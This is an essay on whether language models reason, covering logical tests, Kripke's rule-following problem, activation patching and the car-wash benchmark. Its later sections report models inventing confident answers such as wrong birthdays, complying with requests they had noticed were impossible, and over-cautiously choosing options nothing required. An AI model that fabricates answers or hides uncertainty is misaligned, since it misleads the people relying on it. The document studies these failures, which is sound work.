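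In one example, Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It replied that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off. That is a sensible guess, but the premises don't entail it, because the roll might be standing on its end. Much of Rothschild's evidence concerns such guesses, and he conceded that the models of the time were weaker at the careful reasoning required in logic and mathematics. He therefore makes a better case for general inference than for entailment.

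A machine could also meet the verdict standard without reasoning. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many strings of words in an hour. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. If the programmers modelled the replies on a logician, instead of the imaginary Aunt Bertha that Block suggests, the machine would correctly answer the question about the dax and any other question about validity. Block still holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because people worked out all its answers beforehand.

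Block compares the machine to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are evidence only of the grandmasters' skill. When a model hands a problem to a proof checker, one can similarly ask whose skill the answer shows. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence without any appeal to its inner processes. If so, some line of questioning should expose the machine. But Block's programmers can in principle extend its list of stored conversations to cover a test of any fixed length.

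A real model can't be a complete table of this kind. Choosing four different words from a list of 10,000 invented ones gives about 10^16 arguments like the one about the dax, far too many for a model with billions of parameters to store one by one. So a model that answers correctly on arguments drawn at random from that set isn't looking them up whole. Guessing is also easy to rule out, since the chance of guessing 20 yes-or-no answers correctly in a row is about one in a million. It is harder to rule out that the model uses a short recipe that gives the right answers without applying the rule.

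### Verdicts that depend on form

The form of an argument is what remains when blanks replace its descriptive words. People can recognise it without understanding those words. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives an example from the theory of relativity. If x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, then x lacks a Cauchy surface; x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time; therefore, x lacks a Cauchy surface. A reader who understands neither term can still be confident that the conclusion is true if the premises are. Boghossian takes this as a reason to think that people accept a general rule rather than learning each such inference separately.

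Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes two ways to measure the same generality in a model. The first measures how far the model's probabilities shift when the words change but the logic doesn't, for example when "fep" replaces "dax" throughout. If the only possible answers are "valid" and "invalid", and the probability of "valid" falls from 0.97 to 0.91, the shift is 0.06. A model that always gave both answers a probability of 0.5 would score perfectly on this measure, so the second measures how close the model comes to giving a probability of 1 to a conclusion that the rule permits.

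That works only when the rule permits a single conclusion. If the premises contain two conditionals and the if-part of each, modus ponens permits two conclusions, and two different continuations can't both have a probability above one half. Asking the model whether a stated conclusion follows avoids the problem.

New words alone don't make a strong test. Most of Chan and colleagues' base models behaved as if they simply picked the name that had occurred only once and copied the words after it. That copying rule works just as well on invented words:

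| Premises | Completion by the copying rule | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| If the dax is blick, the wug is torp. The dax is blick. | The wug is torp | Yes |
| If the fep is zorn, the mip is gax. The fep is zorn. | The mip is gax | Yes |
| The wug is torp if the dax is blick. The dax is blick. | The wug is torp | Yes |
| If the dax is blick, the wug is torp. The wug is torp. | The dax is blick | No |
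| If the dax is blick, the wug is torp. The dax is gax. | The wug is torp | No |

The copying rule still gives the right answer when the words and their order change. It fails only when the second premise doesn't match the if-part, so a good test of form needs invalid arguments that closely resemble valid ones.

Even then, no finite set of tests can single out one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this problem from Wittgenstein's work in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. In Kripke's example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 answers 125 to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done before fits both operations. Similarly, a model's answers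 might fit both modus ponens and another rule that agrees with it only for arguments of up to 57 words.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this argument to language models and conclude that success on a fixed benchmark doesn't show that a model has acquired a rule, even when the benchmark contains unfamiliar cases. In their experiments on addition, models were nearly always right on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none eliminated the collapse. Barman and colleagues argue that if a system had acquired the rule, its accuracy would decline gradually as it ran short of memory or precision.

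The collapse is evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks a general procedure for addition. Barman and colleagues note that performance on longer numbers depends strongly on how a model represents the positions of digits. A model might be able to add a column and still fail because it can't find the fortieth one. The corresponding test for the argument about the dax would be to put more and more conditionals between the first premise and the conclusion. If the model suddenly failed at a certain length, we would need to look inside it to find out why.

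### What an output's probability leaves open

Højer thinks it is a mistake to describe language models as reasoning at all. A Markov process is a random process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. A language model fits this description if the state is the text currently in its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. The model is a Markov kernel, a function that assigns a probability distribution to each possible input. Training fits this function to data, but the training objective doesn't enforce logical consistency. Højer concludes that reasoning-like output reflects statistical regularities in the data. He would call what the models do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

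A language model is a Markov kernel that chooses its output by probability, but so are some systems that plainly apply a rule. Suppose a short program compares the second premise of an argument with the if-part of the first. If they match, it gives the then-part a probability of 0.99, spreads the remaining 0.01 over other sentences, and draws a sentence according to those probabilities. This program is a Markov kernel, and it computes modus ponens every time. A table could store exactly the same probabilities for every argument up to some length. The two systems would have the same kernel on those arguments, but only the program would work out its answers from the rule. So even a complete list of a system's probabilities can't show how the system computed them.

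The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves. Marr's example was a cash register, which has to give the same total whatever the order of the items. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that produce the answer. A register might add in decimal or in binary, for example. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears or transistors, or the units and weights of a neural network.

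A Markov kernel describes a model at the computational level, because it gives the output distribution for each input but not the steps between them. The training objective is also at this level. Developers choose the objective, but training determines the algorithm and can produce one that nobody designed. Ku and colleagues mention "induction heads", components that researchers have identified as helping models learn from examples in a prompt. The absence of modus ponens from the objective is therefore weak evidence that a trained model lacks it. It is better evidence for Højer's more modest claim that training doesn't guarantee logical consistency.

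Random sampling also doesn't show whether a network draws entailments. A user can switch from random sampling to greedy decoding without changing anything inside the network, so any rule the network computes after the switch is one it computed before. Block's machine also picks at random, from a list of stored conversations, and it computes no rule of logic.

Rothschild and Højer therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both say that language models perform inference, and both accept that the models make logical mistakes. Rothschild says that people who require the right mental states for reasoning are using "reason" in a different sense from his. Højer starts from definitions of reasoning as logical, systematic thinking, and finds nothing in training or in the architecture that enforces such logic. Their disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means, but they also leave open the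 factual question of what algorithm a particular model uses when it answers that the wug is torp.

### Internal states that follow the rule

To answer that question, researchers can compare the network with a simple program that applies the rule. For modus ponens, the program might have three variables: the if-part of the conditional, the then-part, and a yes-or-no variable for whether the second premise matches the if-part. The hypothesis assigns each variable to some group of activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. The test then takes three steps:

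1. Run the network on the original argument, for which it concludes that the wug is torp.
2. Run it on an argument whose first premise is "If the dax is blick, the fep is torp", and record the activations that supposedly hold the then-part.
3. Run the original argument again, overwriting those activations with the recorded ones. The network should now conclude that the fep is torp, although the text in front of it never mentions a fep.

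A more revealing test would change the matching variable. Researchers could record the variable's activations from an argument whose second premise is "The dax is gax" and insert them into the original run. The network should then answer that nothing follows about the wug, even though its premises entail that the wug is torp. A network that only copied the words after an unrepeated name would have no such variable to change.

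If the network's answers change as the program's would across many swaps of this kind, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. It omits most of the network's detail but preserves the relevant causes and effects. The match can be partial, for example if 93 out of 100 swaps give the predicted answer. Ku and colleagues call the basic technique activation patching, and stress that it goes beyond finding activations that correlate with a concept. A network might encode whether the premises match without using that information in its answer.

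Some successful swaps are weak evidence. Just before the output, the activations already contain the answer, so copying them from one run to another carries the answer across, however the model produced it. Someone who tries enough groups of activations may also find one that fits by luck. A convincing experiment would choose the activations using one set of arguments, test them on another, and check the steps in the middle of the computation. Block's table would fail such an experiment because its only relevant state is its place in the list of conversations. Changing that place replaces everything at once, so no part of the state represents the then-part alone.

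*Inferential Transitions*, by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, gives a philosophical defence of something close to the mechanism standard. They hold that a step from one thought to another is an inference when it happens because of the structure of the thoughts and a logical rule built into the system. They contrast this with association, in which one thought calls up another because the two have often occurred together. If you learned that bananas are really red and that someone had been deceiving you, you would stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But that evidence alone wouldn't break an association between the thoughts of banana and yellow. Breaking it would take repeated experience of one without the other.

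They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues that resembles the comparison in the table above. People read a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for two and a half seconds, and the experimenters then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for the readers to notice. This made q easier to process, but flashing q didn't make p easier to process. If the effect came only from repeating words, it should have appeared in both cases, so the result suggests people can apply modus ponens without being aware of it.

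The definition seems to allow a trained network to have a rule "built in" even if its developers never wrote one, because it concerns how the system would move from one representation to the next, however that tendency arose. The definition also allows for mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count an error as a performance error if another system interferes or something breaks down at a lower level, so a network could have the rule and still reject a valid argument because its conclusion is implausible.

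This makes the standard fairer but also easier to abuse, since a defender could blame every wrong answer on interference. Researchers can test that explanation by using patching to remove the activations that carry plausibility. If the correct verdicts return, they have evidence that something was interfering with a rule; otherwise, the explanation is much weaker.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

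The programmer's short program for modus ponens meets the mechanism standard, yet many people would hesitate to say that it reasons. Boghossian offers an explanation with his taking condition, which requires anyone making an inference to draw the conclusion because they take the premises to support it. One thought causing another isn't enough. A habitually depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but the person doesn't infer the second from the first.

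The condition also distinguishes two attitudes to the same argument. A mathematician should be troubled to learn that an argument is strong but not valid, while a scientist needn't be, because they took the premises to support the conclusion in different ways. For a language model, the corresponding difference would be between treating "the wug is torp" as entailed and treating it as very likely.

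It is hard to say what taking consists of. It might be a belief that the premises support the conclusion, but children seem to reason without such beliefs. A boy playing hide-and-seek may see his friend's bicycle by a tree, think that his friend wouldn't have left it where he was hiding, and conclude that he must be behind the hedge. The boy probably doesn't have the concept of a premise. Boghossian later acknowledged that adults also make quick inferences that seem to involve no separate state of taking.

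Treating the belief as a further premise doesn't work either. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle each equal a third thing.

The Tortoise refuses to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as another premise but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding steps, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one.

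Drawing a conclusion requires a process that moves from the premises to the conclusion without relying on a further premise. Even if a user adds a full statement of modus ponens to a prompt containing the argument about the dax, the network still has to act on that sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the regress of added premises by letting the system carry out its basic rules without representing them as premises.

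Boghossian doesn't think that is enough. Automatic processes might explain quick, unconscious thinking, but he is interested in conscious, voluntary reasoning. He considers whether such reasoning consists of following a rule. This would supply the taking, because someone who follows the rule "answer every e-mail at once" treats an e-mail's arrival as a reason to reply. But following a rule seems to require understanding the rule, seeing that its condition holds and inferring what to do, so explaining inference by rule-following starts another regress. Boghossian ends up accepting rule-following as a basic notion that can't be analyzed further.

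If he is right, nobody can say what to look for in a network. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer an account that is easier to test. They argue that a built-in rule already gives an implicit kind of taking, because the rule guides the step. Explicit taking adds a disposition to endorse the step by thinking "A, therefore B". They imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens in theory but whose mind still applies it, so she makes the inference without endorsing it.

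*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) rejects the taking condition as a test of theories of inference. It proposes that these theories should instead explain what is wrong with concluding from the rain that the streets are wet while denying that the rain is any reason to think so. The puzzle resembles the one G. E. Moore found in "it is raining, but I don't believe it".

Kripke's problem affects all these proposals, since it applies to mental states as well as behaviour. His sceptic grants a person complete knowledge of their own mind and past, then asks what makes it true that they meant plus rather than quus. An instruction in the mind doesn't settle this, because the sceptic can give it a nonstandard interpretation too. Dispositions seem inadequate because they cover only a finite range of cases and describe what someone would do, not what would be correct. Similarly,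 a full record of a network's parameters would determine its output for every input, but calling some of those outputs mistakes requires a standard of correctness from elsewhere.

Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that this standard comes from a community whose members correct one another. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this idea to argue that a machine can match the results of addition without following its rule. Barman and colleagues make the related point that a speaker answers to an ongoing practice, while a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments. This contrast is less clear for models that people use every day. Human raters and checking programs correct them during post-training, and users correct them in conversation, so a defender of the view has to explain why none of this counts. The sceptic's argument also applies to people, so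 it can't by itself show that people follow rules and networks don't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set the problem aside and accept that it may be somewhat indeterminate which rules a mind contains.

Evidence about taking would have to connect a model's assessment of an argument with its drawing of the conclusion. Suppose a user asks a model why the wug is torp and it cites both premises. Boghossian thinks such an answer from a person can be very good evidence of their reason, but the answer doesn't make the premises the reason, because the premises must also have helped cause the conclusion. Researchers could look for a state that underlies the model's answer to whether the premises support the conclusion, then suppress that state. If the model still represented both premises but no longer concluded that the wug is torp, that would be evidence of something like taking. It wouldn't persuade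 anyone who, like Boghossian, requires the reasoning to be conscious.

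## The argument that models fall back on likelihood when they cannot check a condition

Suppose a hospital's chat assistant has the rule "if the person asking is a doctor, give the full dosing table". Someone asks for the table without mentioning their job. If the assistant replies "Since you are a doctor, here is the table", it has written what a valid inference would produce, but without the fact that would justify it.

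Critics of language models suspect that much of their apparent deduction works this way. The argument has no standard statement, but it can be reconstructed from claims that different authors make separately:

1. Training rewards a model for text that fits, whether or not the text is valid.
2. To apply a rule of the form "if C, then D", a reasoner has to establish C.
3. Sometimes the model cannot establish C.
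4. It answers anyway.
5. So its answer reflects likelihood, though it reads like a deduction.

One could call likelihood in this role an "alignment probability", because it measures how well an output fits its prompt and the model's training. (The term has nothing to do with AI alignment.)

Step 5 is trivial if it means only that the model picks its answer by likelihood, since a language model picks all its answers that way, including the correct ones. To be interesting, it has to mean that the answer doesn't depend on whether C holds. It then predicts that the answer will stay the same if someone changes whether C holds and leaves the rest of the prompt nearly the same.

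### Whether training leaves validity to chance

Much of the support for premise 1 comes from Chan and colleagues, who found that base models mostly completed valid and fallacious arguments by the same word pattern. They compare testing a base model's logic to testing whether a tumour classifier can tell a patient's gender. If the classifier did worse at this on older patients, we would learn little about how a system trained to recognise gender would behave. Chan and colleagues think a base model's valid conclusions, like the classifier's ability to tell gender, are a by-product of training for something else.

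They explain how these by-products could arise from two circuits, groups of components that earlier researchers had identified inside language models. One circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". It finds the names, suppresses the repeated one and outputs the other. The second circuit is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, "Potter" becomes likely after the next "Harry".

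A model with only these two circuits would complete "Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Ann did not have lunch. Therefore" with "Sam" and then "made dinner", which is the valid conclusion. It would also be right if the first sentence joined the two claims with "and" or "if and only if" and the second was "Ann had lunch". These correct answers wouldn't show that the model understands all three connectives, because after "Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore", the same circuits would produce "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow.

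The 13 real models behaved much like this imaginary one on sentences with "if". But Chan and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so they could not tell whether these circuits were responsible.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, support the premise mathematically. They prove that fitting a base model to text can produce errors even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid when its likelihood is above a certain threshold. They then consider how often this classifier would be wrong on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The result is

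error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. Base training usually makes δ small. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If the classifier misjudges 20% of statements about birthdays, the model must write false ones at least about 40% of the time.

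However, this inequality gives only limited support to premise 1. Validity follows a pattern because it depends on form, unlike birthdays, where learning some people's doesn't help with anyone else's. If a model's likelihoods separated valid arguments from invalid ones, the classifier would make almost no errors and the inequality would not require the model to make any. Kalai and colleagues mention spelling as something language models already learn this well.

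Another reply is that a training objective doesn't determine the mechanism a model uses to meet it. A base model predicts proofs better if it has an internal procedure for working out what follows from the earlier steps, so training on proofs favours such a procedure if the network can represent it.

Premise 1 is also less accurate for models with post-training, as Chan and colleagues accept. They think correctness becomes part of what makes a continuation likely for such a model, because the responses in fine-tuning are always meant to carry out the instruction successfully. Likelihood still doesn't fully track correctness, because raters also reward other qualities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their preferences can reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance.

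### Pattern matching as a kind of inference

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, question the assumption that pattern matching is a poor substitute for thinking. They replaced most of the content words in various texts with random nonsense and asked language models to translate the results into ordinary English. One model, given a long nonsense passage made from an unpublished text, translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

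In another test, they replaced the content words in a passage on American law with the word BLANK. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the main point, that federal law takes precedence when a state law conflicts with it, and named Massachusetts, the state in the original. That passage came from a published paper and may have been in the training data, but the researchers also used a sports article on the day it appeared, too late for the training data to include it.

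These results are hard to explain as copying, because the model has to combine many weak clues from grammar and context to find a meaning that fits them all. But it still makes errors. The sports article warned readers not to forget a player's "seven years of relative mediocrity", which Gemini 2.5 Pro translated as "earlier seasons of steady growth". This suits an article about an athlete but reverses the meaning. The nonsense words may not have contained enough information to do better, so the error doesn't show a failure of deduction. It does illustrate the argument's prediction that a model will fill in missing information with fluent, likely text and give no sign that it is guessing.

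Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas add that human reasoning also relies on patterns. Adults who can correctly define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one. The two researchers suggest that people reach rigorous conclusions with the help of notations, diagrams and language, which extend what a pattern-matching mind can do. If so, a model that matches patterns might still be able to draw entailments, though success at nonsense translation doesn't show that it can.

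### Using a rule without knowing whether its condition holds

Premise 2 is true of modus ponens, but a reasoner who doesn't know whether C holds can still use the rule in other ways. The hospital's assistant could state a conditional conclusion, such as "If you are a doctor, I can give you the table." It could also reason by cases. If a doctor's request must be logged, and so must anyone else's, the assistant can conclude that the request must be logged without finding out who is asking.

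A reasoner who finds C only probable can also treat D as uncertain and say so. Premise 2 therefore applies only when the answer asserts D outright and has no support for it besides C.

### Three reasons a condition may go unchecked

The "cannot" in premise 3 covers three different situations.

In the first case, C is a fact outside the prompt, such as whether the user is a doctor. Any reasoner could only estimate a probability here, because neither "doctor" nor "not a doctor" follows from what the user wrote. A remark about "my patients" might make it very probable that the user is a doctor, but it wouldn't entail it. The assistant can be at fault for hiding its uncertainty, but not for failing to deduce C. The objection that likelihood has replaced deduction applies only when the premises settle whether C is true.

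In the second, the premises settle C, but working it out takes more computation than the model has available. Suppose a door opens if the number on a card is prime, and the card says 1,003. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and a little over half of similarly sized numbers that pass those tests are prime. Someone with no time for further tests would do best to guess that the door opens, but that guess would be wrong because 1,003 is 17 × 59.

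The amount of computation a model can do depends partly on how much it writes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Models cannot solve some problems however much they write, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key. The solution is fixed, but "I don't know" may be the best answer anyone can give in a reasonable time.

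In the third situation, the prompt never states C, and the reasoner has to notice that it matters. Strictly speaking, the stated premises may not entail an answer without a piece of common knowledge. But a competent person would take that knowledge for granted, so the criticism applies here too.

### The car-wash question

The best-known example of an unstated condition is a question that spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to get their car washed at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post whose author tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Commenters connected the failure to the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The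 problem is how a reasoner can identify which of countless unstated facts matter.

Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked each model the question once, and 42 chose "walk". Some of the explanations read like careful reasoning. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's published answer was that walking is healthier and saves the trouble of parking, and that the customer would have to be there anyway to wait for the car or pick it up.

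A correct answer isn't conclusive either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might say "drive" because it tends to choose that answer, or because the car must be at the car wash. To tell these apart, they compare each question with a version in which the condition no longer applies, such as one about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Step 5 of the argument requires this test.

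One experiment varied the distance to a car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models favoured "walk" over "drive". It did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a condition, it would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. But six of the seven models switched from favouring walking to favouring driving only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The curves for the two errands had similar shapes, with the car-wash curve shifted towards driving.

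On average, this shift reduced the odds of "walk" to "drive" by a factor of between about 7 and 24,000, depending on the model. The six models therefore did respond to the errand, but at short distances their preference for walking was stronger. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout, mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop ten metres away. In all seven, the requirement was one influence on the answer among others. However, Li and colleagues measured the answer immediately after the question, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would favour after writing out their reasoning.

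A second experiment used 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the difficulty of carrying the object and reverses the sensible choice. Human raters checked every pair. Ten models then answered each question seven times with their default reasoning settings. The table shows how often some of them chose the option that the hidden condition requires:

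| Model | When the condition applies | When it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

In the last column, a model that ignored the condition would score 0 and a perfect one 1. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it often acted on one that was absent, so it ranked fourth among the ten models. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the raters' agreement determined which questions stayed in the test.

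According to the argument, models will miss conditions and give the obvious answer, as they do with the car wash. All ten models more often made the opposite mistake, choosing the cautious option when nothing required it. These mistakes still fit step 5, because the models gave the same answer when the condition changed. But they mean the default answer isn't always the one the most striking detail suggests.

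Questions like the car-wash one remained difficult. When an object had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for the other kinds of condition. They chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

### Knowing the condition and using it

It is not clear that the model fails because it "cannot" establish C. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that make no sense, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to proceed in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because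 the researchers kept requests that a strong reasoning model had already failed.

Many of the failures came after the model had noticed the problem. GLM-5.1 recognised the impossibility but complied anyway on 44.0% of the requests, and missed the problem entirely on 28.6%. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact in such cases without the distracting task, the models could often supply it. In these cases the model had the knowledge needed to check C, and sometimes stated that C was false, but its answer didn't depend on that knowledge.

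The surrounding prompt also makes a large difference. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with a template called STAR, in which the model works through the situation, task, action and result. With the template alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials of a follow-up run. When the template was placed inside two longer prompts like those companies use in products, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with the first and 6 of 20 with the second. With the second prompt, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving. The other four replies that recommended driving didn't mention the requirement.

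An obvious remedy is to ask the model to list the necessary conditions first. Li and colleagues tried this and two other general prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved how well the model told the paired questions apart. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 worse, because it applied more conditions that weren't there. The STAR result is therefore good evidence that Sonnet 4.6 can solve the car-wash question, but weaker evidence that a template helps a model handle conditions in general.

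For unstated conditions, premise 3 should therefore be that the model sometimes fails to use C, whether or not it could have established C. Li and colleagues tested models as they stood in July 2026, and the newest models Wu and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Neither study covers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer models may also have seen the original car-wash question in training, so a correct answer to it would now be weaker evidence of reasoning.

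### Guessing, abstaining and asking

Premise 4 is that the model answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace much of this behaviour to the way developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for more information. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this scoring. Because even a wild guess might earn the point, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure, and developers who select models by these scores will favour the one that guesses.

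Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated threshold. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

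This policy requires the model to have some measure of how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues also mention research that found signals of a model's uncertainty in its internal activations. Premise 4 therefore describes a behavior that training encourages and that different scoring could change. A hospital could also reduce guessing by telling its assistant to ask for the user's profession before applying the rule.

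In logic, "I don't know" differs from "it doesn't follow" because it reports a limit of the reasoner rather than making a claim about the premises that can be right or wrong. If a test includes arguments whose conclusions don't follow and accepts "it doesn't follow" as an answer, even all-or-nothing scoring rewards a model for recognising that the premises don't settle a question. The incentive to guess then matters mainly when the model can't work out which answer is correct.

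### From sometimes to always

The evidence so far supports the claim that models sometimes answer without regard to a condition, and for very simple language models there is a proof. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give it two sentences to complete, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct completions are "her mind" and "his mind", but both sentences end with "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities in each case. If it answers "her mind" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first sentence and at least q on the second, so its average error rate is at least one half. The model cannot use the pronoun that decides the answer, so it can only fall back on how often each phrase follows "out of".

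A modern language model can use the whole prompt, so this proof doesn't apply to it. A critic would need a more general argument to show that such models always substitute likelihood for inference.

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) use the word "not" to argue that language models must have "strong hallucinations", in which a model's probability for a claim differs greatly from any that the claim could reasonably have. The probability that it is raining and the probability that it isn't raining must add up to 1. But a language model divides its probability among all the texts it might write, so if it gives any probability to other sentences, its likelihoods for "it is raining" and "it is not raining" add up to less than 1. Every logical truth must also have probability 1, but two different sentences can't both have a likelihood of 1 as the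 next thing written.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on treating the likelihood of a sentence as a degree of belief in what it states. Suppose a program prints "2 + 2 = 4" half the time and "3 + 3 = 6" the other half. Each sentence has a likelihood of 0.5, but what it states has a probability of 1. By Asher and Bhar's definition, the program strongly hallucinates even though it never writes anything false. The same would be true of a logician choosing among true sentences.

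They also argue that a model producing a long chain of deductions must eventually write something that doesn't follow, because the probability of the whole chain falls with every step that is less than certain. But each step can stay just as likely as the one before. If each valid step has a likelihood of 0.999 given the steps before it, a chain of 1,000 steps has a probability of only about 0.37, yet the valid step is still by far the most likely one each time. Greedy decoding would therefore never leave the chain, while random sampling probably would at some point, though it might only choose a different wording or another valid step. The argument does show that likelihoods alone give no guarantee against errors.

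Asher and Bhar's examples and experiments show that the models they used did have this problem. In one case, they told Llama 2 to answer "entailment" if the second sentence couldn't be false when the first was true. The model correctly found that the second sentence couldn't be false, but then answered "neutral". Their remedy treats "not" as an operation that turns a probability of p into 1 − p, instead of leaving the model to process it like any other word. It raised accuracy by 13% on one set of textual entailment problems with negation and by 91% on another. This suggests that these particular models hadn't learned to treat negation consistently by themselves, though better training could change that.

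Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a similarly general conclusion, but by comparing the output of language models with abduction, reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn may suppose that it rained, though a sprinkler could also have wet it. Abduction has the form "if A, then B; B; so perhaps A". Without "perhaps", it is the fallacy that Chan and colleagues' base models produced.

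Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason in this way. They imagine asking a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model lists a weak battery and thick oil, then concludes that the battery is most likely "based on your description", although the user has described almost nothing. They attribute such answers to associations learned from the many human explanations in the training text. They also describe "over-abduction", a model's tendency to offer an explanation when a person might say that more information is needed. This is close to premise 4, and changing the final "so perhaps" to a plain "so" would give step 5.

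Floridi and colleagues claim more broadly that reasoning models are no different, because they too generate one token after another. But a program that applies modus ponens can also generate its output one token at a time, so this alone can't show that a model isn't reasoning. Floridi and colleagues suggest that models that do well on reasoning tests may have seen similar problems in training. They say a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist would reveal this, because a model that has learned only a template should fail to solve it.

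The paired questions are a modest version of that test, since a small change to a familiar situation reverses the right choice. If models always gave the usual answer for a type of situation, their scores for telling the two versions apart would be close to 0. The ten models scored between 0.41 and 0.88, so their answers often did depend on the condition. But the questions concern everyday choices, and a model might have learned from ordinary text that people drive couches home and carry lamps. A test that separates this knowledge from inference needs premises that determine one answer while the more likely wording suggests another.

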